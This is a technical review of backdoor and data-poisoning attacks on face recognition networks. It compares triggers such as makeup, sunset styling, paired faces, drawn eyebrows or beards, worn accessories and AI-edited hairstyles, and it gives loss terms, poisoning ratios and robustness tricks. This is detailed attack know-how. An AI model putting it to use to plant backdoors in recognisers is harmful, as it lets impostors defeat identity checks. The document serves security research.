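Step 4 adds this term to the generator's loss:

1 − cos[M(x_g), M(G(s, r) + ψ)]

Here M turns a picture into the recogniser's internal representation, x_g is a clean photograph of the target, G(s, r) is photograph s with the makeup from reference r, and ψ is random noise. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, so reducing this term makes the representations of the faces with makeup more similar to those of the target's photographs, three of which serve as guides.

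Sun and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of network, using the VGGFace2 dataset and PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. They also ran the attack without steps 4 and 5.

| | PubFig, 62 people | VGGFace2, 270 people |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without steps 4 and 5 | 91.94–97.31% | 99.56–99.75% |
| ASR with all steps | 92.47–98.16% | 99.70–99.90% |

The extra steps raised the ASR by 0.14 to 0.85 percentage points. They raised benign accuracy more, by up to 5.5 points on PubFig. The amount of data may have mattered more than the extra steps. WaNet, which warps images slightly, had an average ASR of 24% on PubFig, which supplied 72 pictures of each person, and almost 100% on VGGFace2, which supplied 500.

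The full attack needs more access than the label "black-box" suggests. Sun and colleagues use the label because the attacker only queries the model and poisons data. However, step 4 uses representations from inside the recogniser, whereas an ordinary query returns only a name or a score, and step 5 replaces data in the middle of a training run. Someone who only publishes a poisoned dataset can do neither, but can still carry out the first three steps, which were enough for an ASR above 91% on every network.

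The first three steps require many false labels. If 270 people have the same number of pictures and the attacker labels a tenth of the dataset as one person, that person will have about 27 poisoned pictures for every genuine one. The makeup may look natural, but anyone who opened the target's folder would see mostly pictures of other people.

It is also unclear how much of the final trigger is makeup. Sun and colleagues report that the adjusted generator produces less obvious makeup than the original but has a slightly higher ASR. Step 4 rewards any change that moves a face towards the target in the recogniser's representation, whether or not the change looks like makeup. Applying the same makeup style with different software could test how much the trigger depends on the makeup itself.

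### Sunset colours and the problem of shortcuts

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the look of a photograph taken at sunset as a trigger. The attack, DFST, assumes that the attacker has the model and the training data and controls the training. The attacker trains a generative model on 250 sunset pictures and a sample of ordinary ones, uses it to restyle some of the training images, and gives these the target label.

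After ordinary poisoning, the network responded to the sunset style as intended, but it also responded to normal pictures with a purple tint. The tint was part of the sunset style and was enough to predict the label, so training did not require the network to learn the rest of the style. Similarly, a network poisoned with BAAT may be responding to the bright hair colours rather than to the hairstyles.

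Cheng and colleagues wanted to remove such shortcuts, partly because a simple feature is easier for a defender to discover. Their method, which they call controlled detoxification, works like this:

1. The attacker compares how strongly each neuron responds to an ordinary picture and to its sunset version. A neuron counts as compromised if the increase is large relative to both its normal response and the strongest response in its layer.
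2. The attacker trains a small generative network, the feature injector, to alter ordinary pictures so that they excite the compromised neurons and get the target label. The injector also has to leave the other neurons alone and change the picture as little as possible. If it succeeds, it has found a shortcut.
3. The attacker adds the altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels and trains the network again. A purple tint now appears in pictures from every class, so it no longer predicts the target.
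4. The attacker repeats the process until the injector fails to find another shortcut.

In Cheng and colleagues' example, the first two rounds found mainly colour filters, and the third found something more complex. The method can remove only shortcuts that the injector can produce, and their injector was slightly simpler than the sunset generator. The method therefore can't guarantee that the network learns "sunset" as a person would understand it.

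Before detoxification, the ASR on photographs of 20 people from VGG-Face was 85.2% with a VGG network and 92.0% with ResNet-50, and on objects and traffic signs it was at least 97.8%. During detoxification, the ASR stayed high on the object and traffic-sign networks that Cheng and colleagues tracked.

As a check, they also showed the sunset pictures to the original, clean networks. These still identified 81% and 74% of the faces correctly, compared with 83% and 82% for ordinary photographs. The sunset style did little to hide who people were, so most of the attack's success must come from the backdoor.

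### Two familiar faces in one picture

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, built a trigger from features the network had already learned. For example, if Tom and Tina appear in the same picture, the network identifies them as a third person. It identifies each of them correctly when they appear alone, and the attack doesn't depend on any particular photograph of either.

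The attacker knows the network, has the training data and runs the training. To make the poisoned pictures, software cuts out one person's face and pastes it next to the other's. For a network trained to recognise 1,283 people, the attack needed only 467 such pictures in a training set of about 600,000. The ASR was 86.3% when the picture showed just the two trigger people and 81.7% when they appeared in the background of someone else's photograph. Accuracy on ordinary pictures remained at 99.7%.

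Pasting leaves a visible seam, which the network can use as another shortcut. Lin and colleagues measured the seam's effect on CIFAR-10, using a backdoor meant to classify a plane and a car joined together as a bird. Without precautions, the ASR was 98.4%, but the network had learned to recognize the seam. They then replaced half of the ordinary training images with correctly labeled images that each joined two examples of the same class, so that seams appeared in every class. The ASR fell to 80.8%.

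The attack that learned the wrong feature therefore scored almost 18 points higher than the attack that learned the right one. The test pictures had seams too, because they came from the same software, so the ASR alone couldn't reveal the mistake.

The same thing could happen with any attribute editor that leaves traces in a picture. Han and colleagues had this problem with their face generator. Their model tended to accept everything the generator produced unless they also trained it on generated faces without the trigger, correctly labelled "fake". BAAT has no such safeguard. HairCLIP edited only Tom's training pictures, so any trace it left would predict "Tom" as reliably as the purple hair did. Adding pictures of other people whom HairCLIP had given ordinary hair would remove that shortcut, but the attacker would then have to alter more than one person's photographs.

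Two people side by side aren't a facial attribute, and a system that crops each face before recognising it would separate them. But a trigger could combine two attributes of one face. Beards and round glasses are each common, but fewer people have both, so a trigger that required the pair would be activated by accident less often without looking strange. Lin and colleagues tested pairs of people and pairs of objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, but not pairs of facial attributes.

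### Eyebrows, lips, glasses and beards

*FIDA* puts the backdoor into a self-supervised encoder, which learns from unlabelled photographs to turn each face into an embedding. Developers can download such an encoder and train a small classifier on top of it without collecting a large labelled dataset.

The attacker here supplies the encoder. They start with a clean encoder, have full access to its parameters, and continue training it using 24,939 face photographs and ten reference pictures of the target class. They don't know what the developer will use the encoder for and can't interfere with the classifier's training. The developer's data and labels can all be clean.

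The part of the training objective that creates the backdoor is

L_0 = −E[s(f'(T(x)), f'(r))]

where f' is the altered encoder, T(x) is a photograph with the trigger, r is a reference picture and s is cosine similarity. Minimising it moves triggered faces towards the target class. This resembles step 4 of the makeup attack, except that the attacker adjusts the encoder, whereas Sun and colleagues adjusted the pictures. Two other terms keep the embeddings of clean pictures close to the originals. A further term is meant to help triggered pictures get past certain defences, and the attack works about as well without it.

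*FIDA* compares four triggers in otherwise identical conditions, with a classifier that sorts photographs into five racial categories:

| Trigger | How software draws it | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | fills them in with dark grey | 99.82% |
| Lips | blends a red layer over them | 98.71% |
| Glasses | positions and scales them using the eyes | 96.07% |
| Beard | adds texture to the lower face, with a colour that suits the person | 81.86% |

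According to *FIDA*, a beard makes a consistent link to the target harder to learn because it covers a broader and more variable part of the face. The variability seems more important than the breadth, since Cheng and colleagues' networks learned a sunset style very well even though it covers the entire picture. A beard's colour and shape both depend on the face beneath it, while the eyebrows get the same dark grey on every face, so the eyebrow trigger is quite close to a pixel patch that moves with the person's features.

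Real beards could also make a drawn beard less effective as a trigger. Some of the attacker's 24,939 photographs presumably show bearded men, and the loss terms that protect clean pictures push the encoder to represent these men as it did before. The encoder then has to treat a drawn beard differently from a real one. But the same argument applies to glasses, which had an ASR of 96%.

The gap between eyebrows and beard is about 18 points, and changing the encoder's training method or architecture made as much difference. With the eyebrow trigger, the ASR was 80.04% when the encoder was trained with MoCo v2, a different self-supervised method, and 84.71% when it was a VGG-16 network. A ranking of triggers from one configuration might therefore not hold in another. When the attacker left out L_0, 45.30% of triggered pictures still got the target label, so the baseline for these rates is not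 zero.

These results are for 64 × 64 pixel images and broad categories, so it is uncertain whether a beard would be the hardest of the four for a system that has to identify individuals. *Backdoors hidden in facial features*, by Xue, He and colleagues, does attack face recognition, with an attacker who knows nothing about the model. Its triggers were masks shaped like eyebrows and beards, and its highest ASR was 100% on both models tested. But the triggers changed as little as 0.16% of an image's pixels, and when the change is that small, the beard or eyebrow serves more to hide a pattern than to act as the trigger itself.

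### What the attacker has to control

The table puts these attacks next to BAAT. The tasks and datasets differ, so the ASRs give only a rough comparison.

| Trigger | What the attacker controls | Labels | Task | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairstyle | one person's training photographs | correct | 20 people | 78–81% |
| App filters | training data | false | 10 people | 58–95% |
| Expressions | training data, including everyone's expression | false | 10 people | 30–90% |
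| Wide smile | added pictures only | false | real or generated | over 99% |
| Makeup, all steps | training data, replaced halfway, and the half-trained model | false | 62 or 270 people | 92–99.9% |
| Sunset style | data, model and training | false | 20 people | 85–92% |
| Two people together | data, model and training | false | 1,283 people | 82–86% |
| Drawn facial features | the encoder | none needed | 5 categories | 82–99.8% |

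The type of attribute alone doesn't predict how easily a network will learn it. Makeup was the weakest of Sarkar and colleagues' filters, with an ASR of 68% at best, while Sun and colleagues got above 99% with it. Sun and colleagues had far more photographs and applied the makeup differently.

Consistency and rarity are better guides to which attributes work as triggers. Grey eyebrows look much the same on everyone, and a purple tint looks the same in every picture. An expression varies from person to person, and it can be a good predictor only if clean photographs don't contain it. Sarkar and colleagues ensured this by choosing everyone's pictures. But consistency and rarity also make an attribute less attractive to an attacker, because a trigger with more consistent pixels is more like a white square, and people are more likely to notice a rare one.

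False labels seem to help the attacker more than control of the training does. They make even faint makeup useful for the network to learn, and Sun and colleagues' extra access to the half-trained model added less than one point. Lin and colleagues used their control of the training to stop the network from learning the seam, and the ASR went down. Cheng and colleagues used theirs for a similar purpose. In both cases, this control influenced which feature the network learned but did not make the attack succeed more often.

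Encoders are an exception, since the attacker in *FIDA* gets high ASRs without changing any labels. But that attacker has to persuade developers to build on an encoder from an untrusted source. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only add photographs to a dataset, and whose labels have to pass a check. The high figures for makeup and smiles offer little guidance on how well that attacker would do, because they all come from experiments with false labels.

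## Triggers worn by real people: what photographs have shown

In published attacks that use hairstyles, makeup or beards, software almost always adds the trigger to an existing photograph. A few research groups have instead photographed volunteers wearing real triggers. These were accessories, such as glasses, earrings and bandanas, so the results apply to hairstyles only by analogy. The results help explain which worn objects a face recogniser learns to respond to, and what happens when the pose or lighting changes.

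### Glasses on five friends

Chen and colleagues, whose digital attack pasted pictures of glasses onto faces, also tried real glasses. They took 50 photographs, with no digital editing, of five friends wearing black sunglasses and then red-framed reading glasses, each from five angles.

To test one friend, they put 20 photographs of the other four friends wearing the same glasses into the training set under the target's name. They also added as many as 180 other face photographs, after using software to blend a faint picture of the glasses onto each one. The training set contained no photographs of the friend being tested, so the network had to recognise the glasses on a new face.

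The results varied from person to person. With the sunglasses, two friends reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after 40 poisoned pictures, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. With 80 poisoned pictures everyone reached at least 20%, but each friend had only five test photographs per pair, so 20% means one photograph worked. Chen and colleagues call this a severe threat because everybody has at least one angle that works. An attacker at a real door would still have to find that angle, and each failed attempt could attract attention.

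Starting from VGG-Face, a network already trained on 2.6 million clean face pictures, gave no extra protection. With the reading glasses, one friend reached 100% on VGG-Face after 20 poisoned pictures, while 200 were not enough for the same friend on DeepID, the network in the main test.

### Seven objects on ten volunteers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (2020, revised 2021). They used a phone to take 3,205 pictures of six women and four men, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, earrings, a white sticker, coloured dots and two designs of face tattoo.

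As in BadNets, the attacker labels the pictures containing the trigger with the target's name. These pictures made up 25% of the training data, and the researchers chose training settings that favoured the attack to see how well it could work at best. They tested three kinds of network, each pretrained on a large face dataset and then adapted to the volunteers.

For six of the seven objects, attack success rates were mostly above 90%. The earrings reached only 58% to 85%, depending on the network. Their small size alone can't explain this, since the dots and tattoos were small too.

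An attacker could rarely count on supplying a quarter of the training data. In the 2020 version of the study, 10% was enough for every object except the earrings. Wenger and colleagues also mixed their volunteers with 65 public figures whose pictures the attacker couldn't touch, which gave these results:

| Object | ASR with 75 people |
|---|---|
| Bandana | 97.7% |
| Tattoo, outline | 95.7% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 91.7% |
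| Sunglasses | 91.2% |
| Coloured dots | 84.3% |
| White sticker | 72.9% |
| Earrings, three designs | 51.2–64.4% |

In models that recognised up to 500 people, the sunglasses and the bandana still had attack success rates above 95%. The researchers also used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting. Software detected the faces in the video, and the model identified 95% of them as the target.

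However, the same ten volunteers appear in the training and test photographs. If Tina is a volunteer and Tom is the target, the training set contains photographs of Tina in sunglasses labelled "Tom", and the test uses other photographs of Tina in the same sunglasses. The network could do well by learning what each volunteer looks like in sunglasses. Chen and colleagues' test is much smaller, but it is better evidence that a trigger can work on someone the training set never shows wearing it. A hairstyle trigger planted with correct labels also has to work on such people, because Tom is the only person the training set shows with the hairstyle.

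### Why the earrings failed, and what this means for hair

Wenger and colleagues considered whether the earrings performed poorly because the pre-trained networks they had started from happened to handle earrings badly, but other pre-trained networks gave the same pattern. They also considered whether the problem was that earrings move about or disappear behind hair. To check this, they pasted identical, fully visible earrings onto everyone's ears. The attack success rate was only 41.0%, lower than with the real earrings.

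The third explanation was the trigger's location. The researchers mapped the parts of each picture that most influenced the model's answer, and the maps highlighted the face even when the person wore earrings. They then used editing software to move the objects and trained new models. On VGG-16, earrings moved to the middle of the face had an attack success rate of 99%, while a bandana moved down to the neck had 72%.

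The other two networks make the picture less clear:

| Object | Network | ASR on face | ASR off face | Benign accuracy on face | Benign accuracy off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | ResNet-50 | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana | ResNet-50 | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
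| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck had a higher ASR than sunglasses over the eyes. But in five of the six rows, moving the object off the face lowered benign accuracy by at least 16 percentage points. Wenger and colleagues suggest that when a network can't easily link the earrings in a photograph of Tina to the label "Tom", it links something about her face to that label instead, and then classifies her as Tom even when she isn't wearing them. Some of the high off-face ASRs may therefore occur because the model predicts "Tom" too often, with or without the trigger.

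A hairstyle mostly surrounds the face, as earrings do, which is a reason to expect it to be a weaker trigger. But it can cover far more of the picture than sunglasses worn at the neck, and a fringe covers part of the face.

How the network learned may matter as much as where the trigger is. Wenger and colleagues took networks that had already learned to identify people by their faces and retrained only the last layers. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on 20 people. Hair is a useful clue to who those people are, and an ASR of around 80% suggests that the networks learned to use it. Zhu and colleagues didn't try purple hair on a network that had already learned to rely on faces.

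### Angle, distance and light

Wenger and colleagues took most of their photographs under good conditions, with people facing the camera. Brightening and darkening the pictures in Photoshop had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). This is weak evidence about real lighting, because a uniform change in brightness doesn't produce the shadows and reflections of a real lamp. Blur, compression and noise lowered both the ASR and benign accuracy, although the bandana still worked well as a trigger.

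In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) objected to these ideal conditions and to how closely the test photographs resembled the poisoned ones. In their own test, the attacker wore black-framed glasses or a black paper-like shape on the forehead, either a 6 cm square or a triangle. They took photographs in simple scenes and in complex ones, where conditions such as angle, distance and light changed.

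They also tried to prepare the network for such changes. In each round of training, every poisoned picture had a 50% chance of being transformed. The transformations scaled the picture by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, rotated it, changed the apparent viewing angle, altered its brightness and added noise.

| Trigger | Simple scene | Complex scene | Simple scene, transformed training | Complex scene, transformed training |
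|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 91% | 5% | 99% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 11% | 97% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 9% | 100% | 79% |

Each setting had only 20 photographs, so small differences in the table mean little. But the ASR fell by more than 80 percentage points in complex scenes, and the transformations recovered most of the loss. In a separate test with 50 poisoned pictures among 10,000, the transformations raised the complex-scene ASR from 15% to 90%.

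The transformations take place during training, which an attacker who only supplies photographs doesn't control. That attacker could supply transformed copies instead, and some developers transform their training pictures anyway. Wenger and colleagues flipped, rotated and shifted theirs. This and the much larger share of poisoned pictures may help explain why their bandana trigger still worked on video.

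The method suits a flat shape such as a square, because tilting a picture of it looks much like photographing it at an angle. But turning a picture of someone's head can't reveal the hair on the far side. The attacker would need pictures of a hairstyle from many angles to train a network to respond to it from those angles.

Hair also changes shape. The most similar worn trigger is a T-shirt, which *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used against object detectors, models that find people and things in a scene. The blue shirt with a bear on it was meant to make the detector miss whoever wore it. In two videos of an indoor crowd, about 480 frames in total, the attack had an ASR of 100% against three detectors. Five students also took turns wearing the blue shirt while the others wore the same style in four other colours. None of those four set off the backdoor, although the detectors had seen only two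 of them in training. So a soft, creased trigger can work in front of a real camera, at least when it has a distinctive colour. But detecting a person is a different task from identifying one, and the shirt didn't have to outweigh the wearer's facial features.

### Objects that resemble the trigger

People wear similar things, so a backdoor with a worn trigger can be set off by other accessories, a problem that a rare pixel pattern mostly avoids. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time.

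The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories set it off about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, from which the network learned not to associate most eyewear with "Tom". When the researchers left those three out and trained new models, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

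An attacker can reproduce this effect deliberately. When Wenger and colleagues added training photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled with their real names, accidental activation became much less common but did not stop.

With a hairstyle trigger, the network may learn to ignore some other hairstyles from the ordinary photos in the dataset, since nearly everyone in them has hair and is labeled with their own name. But if none of those photos show green hair, it might still set off a backdoor meant for purple hair.

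### Poisoned photographs that don't show the trigger

The attacks on the volunteers and the five friends all needed false labels. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026), Dao, Doan and Wong tried to plant a physical backdoor using correctly labeled training pictures that never showed the trigger.

Ten volunteers were photographed wearing seven trigger objects, which gave 9,790 pictures. The recogniser had to tell apart 100 people: the ten volunteers and 90 public figures from PubFig. Only the volunteers wore the triggers.

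Dao and colleagues argue that a network has to learn a worn trigger differently from a digital one. A white square has the same pixels in training and at test time, so the network only has to memorise them. Real sunglasses look smaller from further away, tilt with the head and reflect the light. To recognise them, the network has to generalise by responding to what all these views have in common.

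Their attack is for one chosen person. Suppose that Tina wants to pass as Tom by wearing sunglasses. With false labels, the attacker would add photographs of Tina in sunglasses to the training set under Tom's name. In each training step, the network computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters, and these photographs would push it towards calling Tina "Tom" when she wears the sunglasses. Dao and colleagues make faint changes to Tom's own photographs so that they push in the same direction. One version of the attack, gradient matching, chooses the changes to minimise

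1 − cos(∇L_poison, ∇L_trigger)

where ∇L_poison is the gradient computed on Tom's altered photographs and ∇L_trigger is the gradient on photographs of Tina in sunglasses with the label "Tom". If the two directions agree, training on correctly labelled pictures of Tom has much the same effect as training on mislabelled pictures of Tina. A second version, feature matching, brings the average internal representation of Tom's altered photographs closer to that of Tina in sunglasses. A third, parameter matching, compares the parameters themselves after some training.

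The attacker altered 10% of Tom's photographs (30 for the sunglasses and 26 for a fake beard), changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table compares the attack's success rates with those of four simpler attacks. In each pair of figures, the first is for a victim who retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, and the second is for one who retrained the whole network.

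| What the attacker puts in the training set | Labels | Sunglasses | Fake beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target wearing the real object | correct | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Label-consistent attack with a pasted object | correct | 1.7% / 0.1% | 12.6% / 1.0% |
| Tina with a pasted picture of the object | false | 72.7% / 17.3% | 85.7% / 59.5% |
| Tina wearing the real object | false | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.7% / 100.0% |
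| Parameter matching | correct | 88.6% / 65.8% | 100.0% / 99.8% |
| Gradient matching | correct | 95.2% / 99.1% | 99.3% / 100.0% |
| Feature matching | correct | 98.2% / 99.3% | 100.0% / 100.0% |

The high figures come from trying each trigger on only one randomly chosen pair of people, and the attacker used half of the test photographs to design the changes. The reuse of test photographs seems to be a minor problem. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used separate photographs for design and testing, and gradient matching still had ASRs of 97.8% to 100% with sunglasses on five pairs of people.

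The attacker also needs to know which kind of network the victim will use. In a test on animal pictures with a tennis ball as the trigger, changes designed on ResNet-18 had an ASR of 81.5% on that network and at most 0.4% on three others. Designing the changes on several kinds of network together largely solved this problem.

The face results only partly support the argument about generalisation. Thirty mislabelled photographs of real sunglasses did as well as any of the new methods, so the network could generalise from ordinary photographs. If the argument is right, the new methods should have a bigger advantage with a trigger that varies more in size and position, such as the tennis ball. With the whole network retrained, gradient matching reached 75.3% on the animal pictures, compared with 73.0% for mislabelled photographs of real tennis balls. That gap is smaller than the variation between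 training runs, and the other two new methods did worse than the mislabelled photographs.

The attack in the first row of the table is most like BAAT, because the target wears the trigger in correctly labelled photographs. Its ASR of 0% is some evidence that a physical version of BAAT would fail, but the attacker poisoned about a tenth of the target's photographs, while Zhu and colleagues poisoned 80%.

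The earlier version of the study found much more variation. On ResNet-50, the same simple attack reached 81.5% for one pair of people and 0% for the other four. The target in the successful pair often wore eyeglasses, and sunglasses caused some misidentifications even before poisoning. On VGG-16, the results for six pairs ranged from 0% to 98.6%. If hair behaves like sunglasses, whether a real haircut works as a trigger could depend largely on who wears it and whom they want to impersonate.

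### Pasted pictures and real objects

An attacker who edits a hairstyle into the training photographs and then gets that haircut relies on the network to respond to the real hairstyle as it does to the edited one. Several of these studies tried the same approach with accessories.

Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out with software, and pasted them onto clean photographs of the volunteers. They trained models on these edited pictures and then tested them on photographs of people wearing the real objects. The real objects activated the backdoor, and the researchers concluded that edited pictures can replace real ones during training.

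Other results are less encouraging for the attacker. Chen and colleagues found that the faint pasted glasses needed help from some photographs of real ones. In Dao and colleagues' table, mislabelled pictures with pasted sunglasses had an ASR of only 17.3% when the victim retrained the whole network, compared with 99.5% for photographs of the real pair. The earlier version of their study also tried designing the gradient-matching changes from pasted sunglasses instead of worn ones:

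| Pair of people | ASR, pasted sunglasses | ASR, worn sunglasses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| 2–0 | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| 6–8 | 68.6% | 98.3% |
| 9–5 | 66.3% | 97.8% |

The amount of poisoned data probably explains part of the disagreement. Poisoned pictures made up a quarter of the training data in Wenger and colleagues' main tests and about 0.3% in Dao and colleagues'. With as few examples as Dao and colleagues used, a network is less likely to learn a version of the trigger broad enough to include the real object.

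In these experiments, the pasted picture showed the same object that people later wore. A hairstyle made by an attribute editor exists only in the edited picture, so a hairdresser would have to imitate it.

### A fake beard, but no real hair

No study from 2022 to 2026 seems to have photographed people with a real haircut, a wig or dyed hair as the trigger. The nearest substitute is Dao and colleagues' fake beard, which is at least made to look like hair. The earlier version of their study compared it with the other six objects, using gradient matching with changes half as large as in the later one:

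| Object | ASR, pair 7–3 | ASR, pair 9–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Sticker | 0.0% | 65.1% |

The fake beard that Dao and colleagues used worked better than the results for *FIDA*'s software-drawn beard might suggest. This makes sense because *FIDA*'s beard changed with every face, while theirs had to work on only one person at a time. Theirs was also a single prop, which varies less between photographs than beards grown by different people.

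The hat is also informative because it covers roughly the same part of the picture as a hairstyle. It worked fairly well for one pair and poorly for the other, with large differences between training runs. The headband was almost useless here, although a bandana was one of the best triggers for Wenger and colleagues. As with the sticker, the choice of people and the method of attack seem to matter as much as the object.

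Dao and colleagues also found that a worn trigger works better when it hides the features that a network uses to recognise the wearer. They compared two people wearing the same trigger, with the same target. A clean model had much more trouble recognising one of them, and the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time for that person and 86.8% for the other. Unlike sunglasses or a beard, a hi-top doesn't cover any of the face, so the network still has all the usual evidence of who the wearer is.

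Nobody has run the experiment with hair, perhaps because ten volunteers can try on seven accessories in an afternoon but can't each get seven haircuts. Wigs would be an obvious compromise. Some researchers prefer software even for objects that are easy to wear. In 2026, Herath and colleagues used an image editor to add masks and sunglasses to existing photographs, and discarded the results with obvious flaws.

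Dao and colleagues mention BAAT only briefly, objecting that it "requires digital manipulation at test time". Zhu and colleagues did test it that way, but that doesn't establish that the attack requires it. A few photographs of someone with a purple hi-top could begin to show whether it does.

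## From edited pictures to real hair

Zhu and colleagues' attack success rate (ASR) of about 80% means that their network usually classified someone else's photograph as "Tom" after HairCLIP had added a purple hi-top. To guess how the network would respond to a real purple hi-top, we need to know which feature of the edited pictures it was responding to. It could have learned to respond to the hair, which is the obvious candidate, or to other changes, since HairCLIP also redraws the face and the background.

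### How HairCLIP changes a hairstyle

Someone retouching a photograph by hand would paint over the hair and leave the other pixels alone. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *HairCLIP*, took a different approach. Their editor draws a completely new picture:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a latent code w, which consists of 18 lists of 512 numbers. The code tells StyleGAN2, a generator that learned to draw faces from photographs, what to draw.
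2. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, turns the descriptions of the cut and the colour into two more lists of 512 numbers.
3. A mapper network takes the code and the descriptions and computes a change, Δw. The cut affects the parts of the code that control the picture's larger structures, and the colour affects the part that controls fine detail.
4. StyleGAN2 draws a picture from the new code, w + Δw.

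If g is the generator, the edited picture is g(w + Δw). The generator produces every pixel, including those of Tina's eyes and the wall behind her. Even if Δw were zero, the result would be g(w), a reconstruction that resembles the photograph but doesn't match it exactly.

To keep people recognisable, Wei and colleagues trained the mapper with a loss that includes the term

1 − cos[R(g(w + Δw)), R(g(w))]

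where R is a face recogniser that turns a picture into an embedding. They also tried leaving this term out. On 4,400 pictures, the similarity between the faces before and after editing, as measured by a different face recogniser, fell from 0.85 to 0.25 (identical faces would score 1). So changing the hair in the latent code tends to change the face too, and training has to counteract this.

The term compares the edited picture with the reconstruction g(w), not with the original photograph, so it does not correct for any likeness that the encoder loses in step 1.

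With the term included, similarity averaged 0.83 across ten hair descriptions. It was 0.87 to 0.90 for the three that changed only the colour, and 0.76 to 0.82 for the three that changed both cut and colour, as BAAT's purple hi-top does.

The pixels outside the hair also changed. Wei and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.8 decibels there, which corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, TUAP's fixed pattern worked about half the time with changes of at most 4 levels. Changes of about 10 levels are therefore large enough for a network to learn, although HairCLIP's changes vary from picture to picture.

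HairCLIP can also fail on rare hairstyles, because StyleGAN2 can generate only the kinds of hair it has learned. This is a problem for BAAT, which needs a rare hairstyle. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of Tom's 320 edited photographs show a convincing hi-top.

### What else the network could have learned

Tom's edited photographs are the only training images generated by StyleGAN2. Any trace it leaves in them, such as an unusual texture, could therefore become a shortcut to "Tom", like the seams in Lin and colleagues' pictures.

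Neural networks can learn to detect such traces. Wei and colleagues suggest using existing detectors of generated images against malicious uses of HairCLIP, citing a 2020 paper titled *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. These detectors are neural networks, so a face recogniser could learn the same traces, much as Han and colleagues' forgery detector did.

The edit may also make Tina look less like herself, which would make the network less likely to answer "Tina" and any trigger more effective. Loss of likeness alone should produce a variety of wrong names, not "Tom" in particular. But only Tom's training photographs include faces that an editor has slightly altered, so the network could have learned to answer "Tom" when a face looks slightly altered.

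Both explanations are inferences from how HairCLIP works. No experiment has shown that BAAT depends on either. Zhu and colleagues didn't rule them out, because they tested the poisoned network only on ordinary photographs and on pictures given the trigger hairstyle, always by the same editor. Their appendix contains no further experiments, only the proof of Theorem 1.

Some of their tests of defences give indirect evidence. In one, an auto-encoder (a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it) processed each picture before it reached the classifier. This should disturb fine traces but leave a purple hi-top clearly visible. The ASR fell from 80.60% to 68.55%, so fine traces probably aren't the main trigger. Broader changes, such as smoother skin, could survive both the auto-encoder and the resizing of every picture to 128 × 128 pixels.

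Another defence, ShrinkPad, shrinks the picture slightly and pads it back to its original size. Shrinking it by 12 pixels lowered the ASR to 35.65%, while benign accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. People would still easily recognise a purple hi-top that is 9% smaller, so the network seems to have learned something more dependent on size and position than the hairstyle as people understand it.

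Zhu and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network's answer. For the edited faces, the maps highlighted roughly the outline of the head, or even the whole picture, rather than just the hair. This fits with the network using more than hair, but the maps are crude. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 divides a picture of this size into only 4 × 4 cells, which is too coarse to separate a fringe from a forehead.

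### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A researcher could show the poisoned network several new kinds of picture. The table gives the network's expected answer for a picture of Tina if the network relied entirely on one feature.

| Test picture | Relies on hair | Relies on generator traces | Relies on altered likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bob made by HairCLIP | "Tina" | "Tom" | often "Tom" |
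| Purple hi-top made by an unrelated editor | "Tom" | "Tina" | depends on the editor |
| HairCLIP's purple hair pasted onto the original photograph | "Tom" | "Tom" less often | "Tina" |
| Tina in a purple hi-top wig | "Tom" | "Tina" | "Tina" |

The brown bob is the easiest to try because it needs no new software or training. An even simpler version would leave the hair unchanged and show the network the reconstruction g(w). Zhu and colleagues could also have tested the network from each of their four hairstyle experiments on the pictures from the other three. If the network trained on purple hi-tops also classified a face with a green jewfro as "Tom", it would have learned to respond either to bright hair in general or to something about HairCLIP's edits.

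A second editor would have to be quite different from the first. *HairCLIPv2* (2023), for example, might leave similar traces because it also uses StyleGAN, even though it blends features of different pictures inside the generator. An editor based on a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise, would be a stricter test.

Pasting in only the hair leaves Tina's face as the camera recorded it. With a mask M that selects the hair in the edited picture, the test picture is

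x' = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ g(w + Δw)

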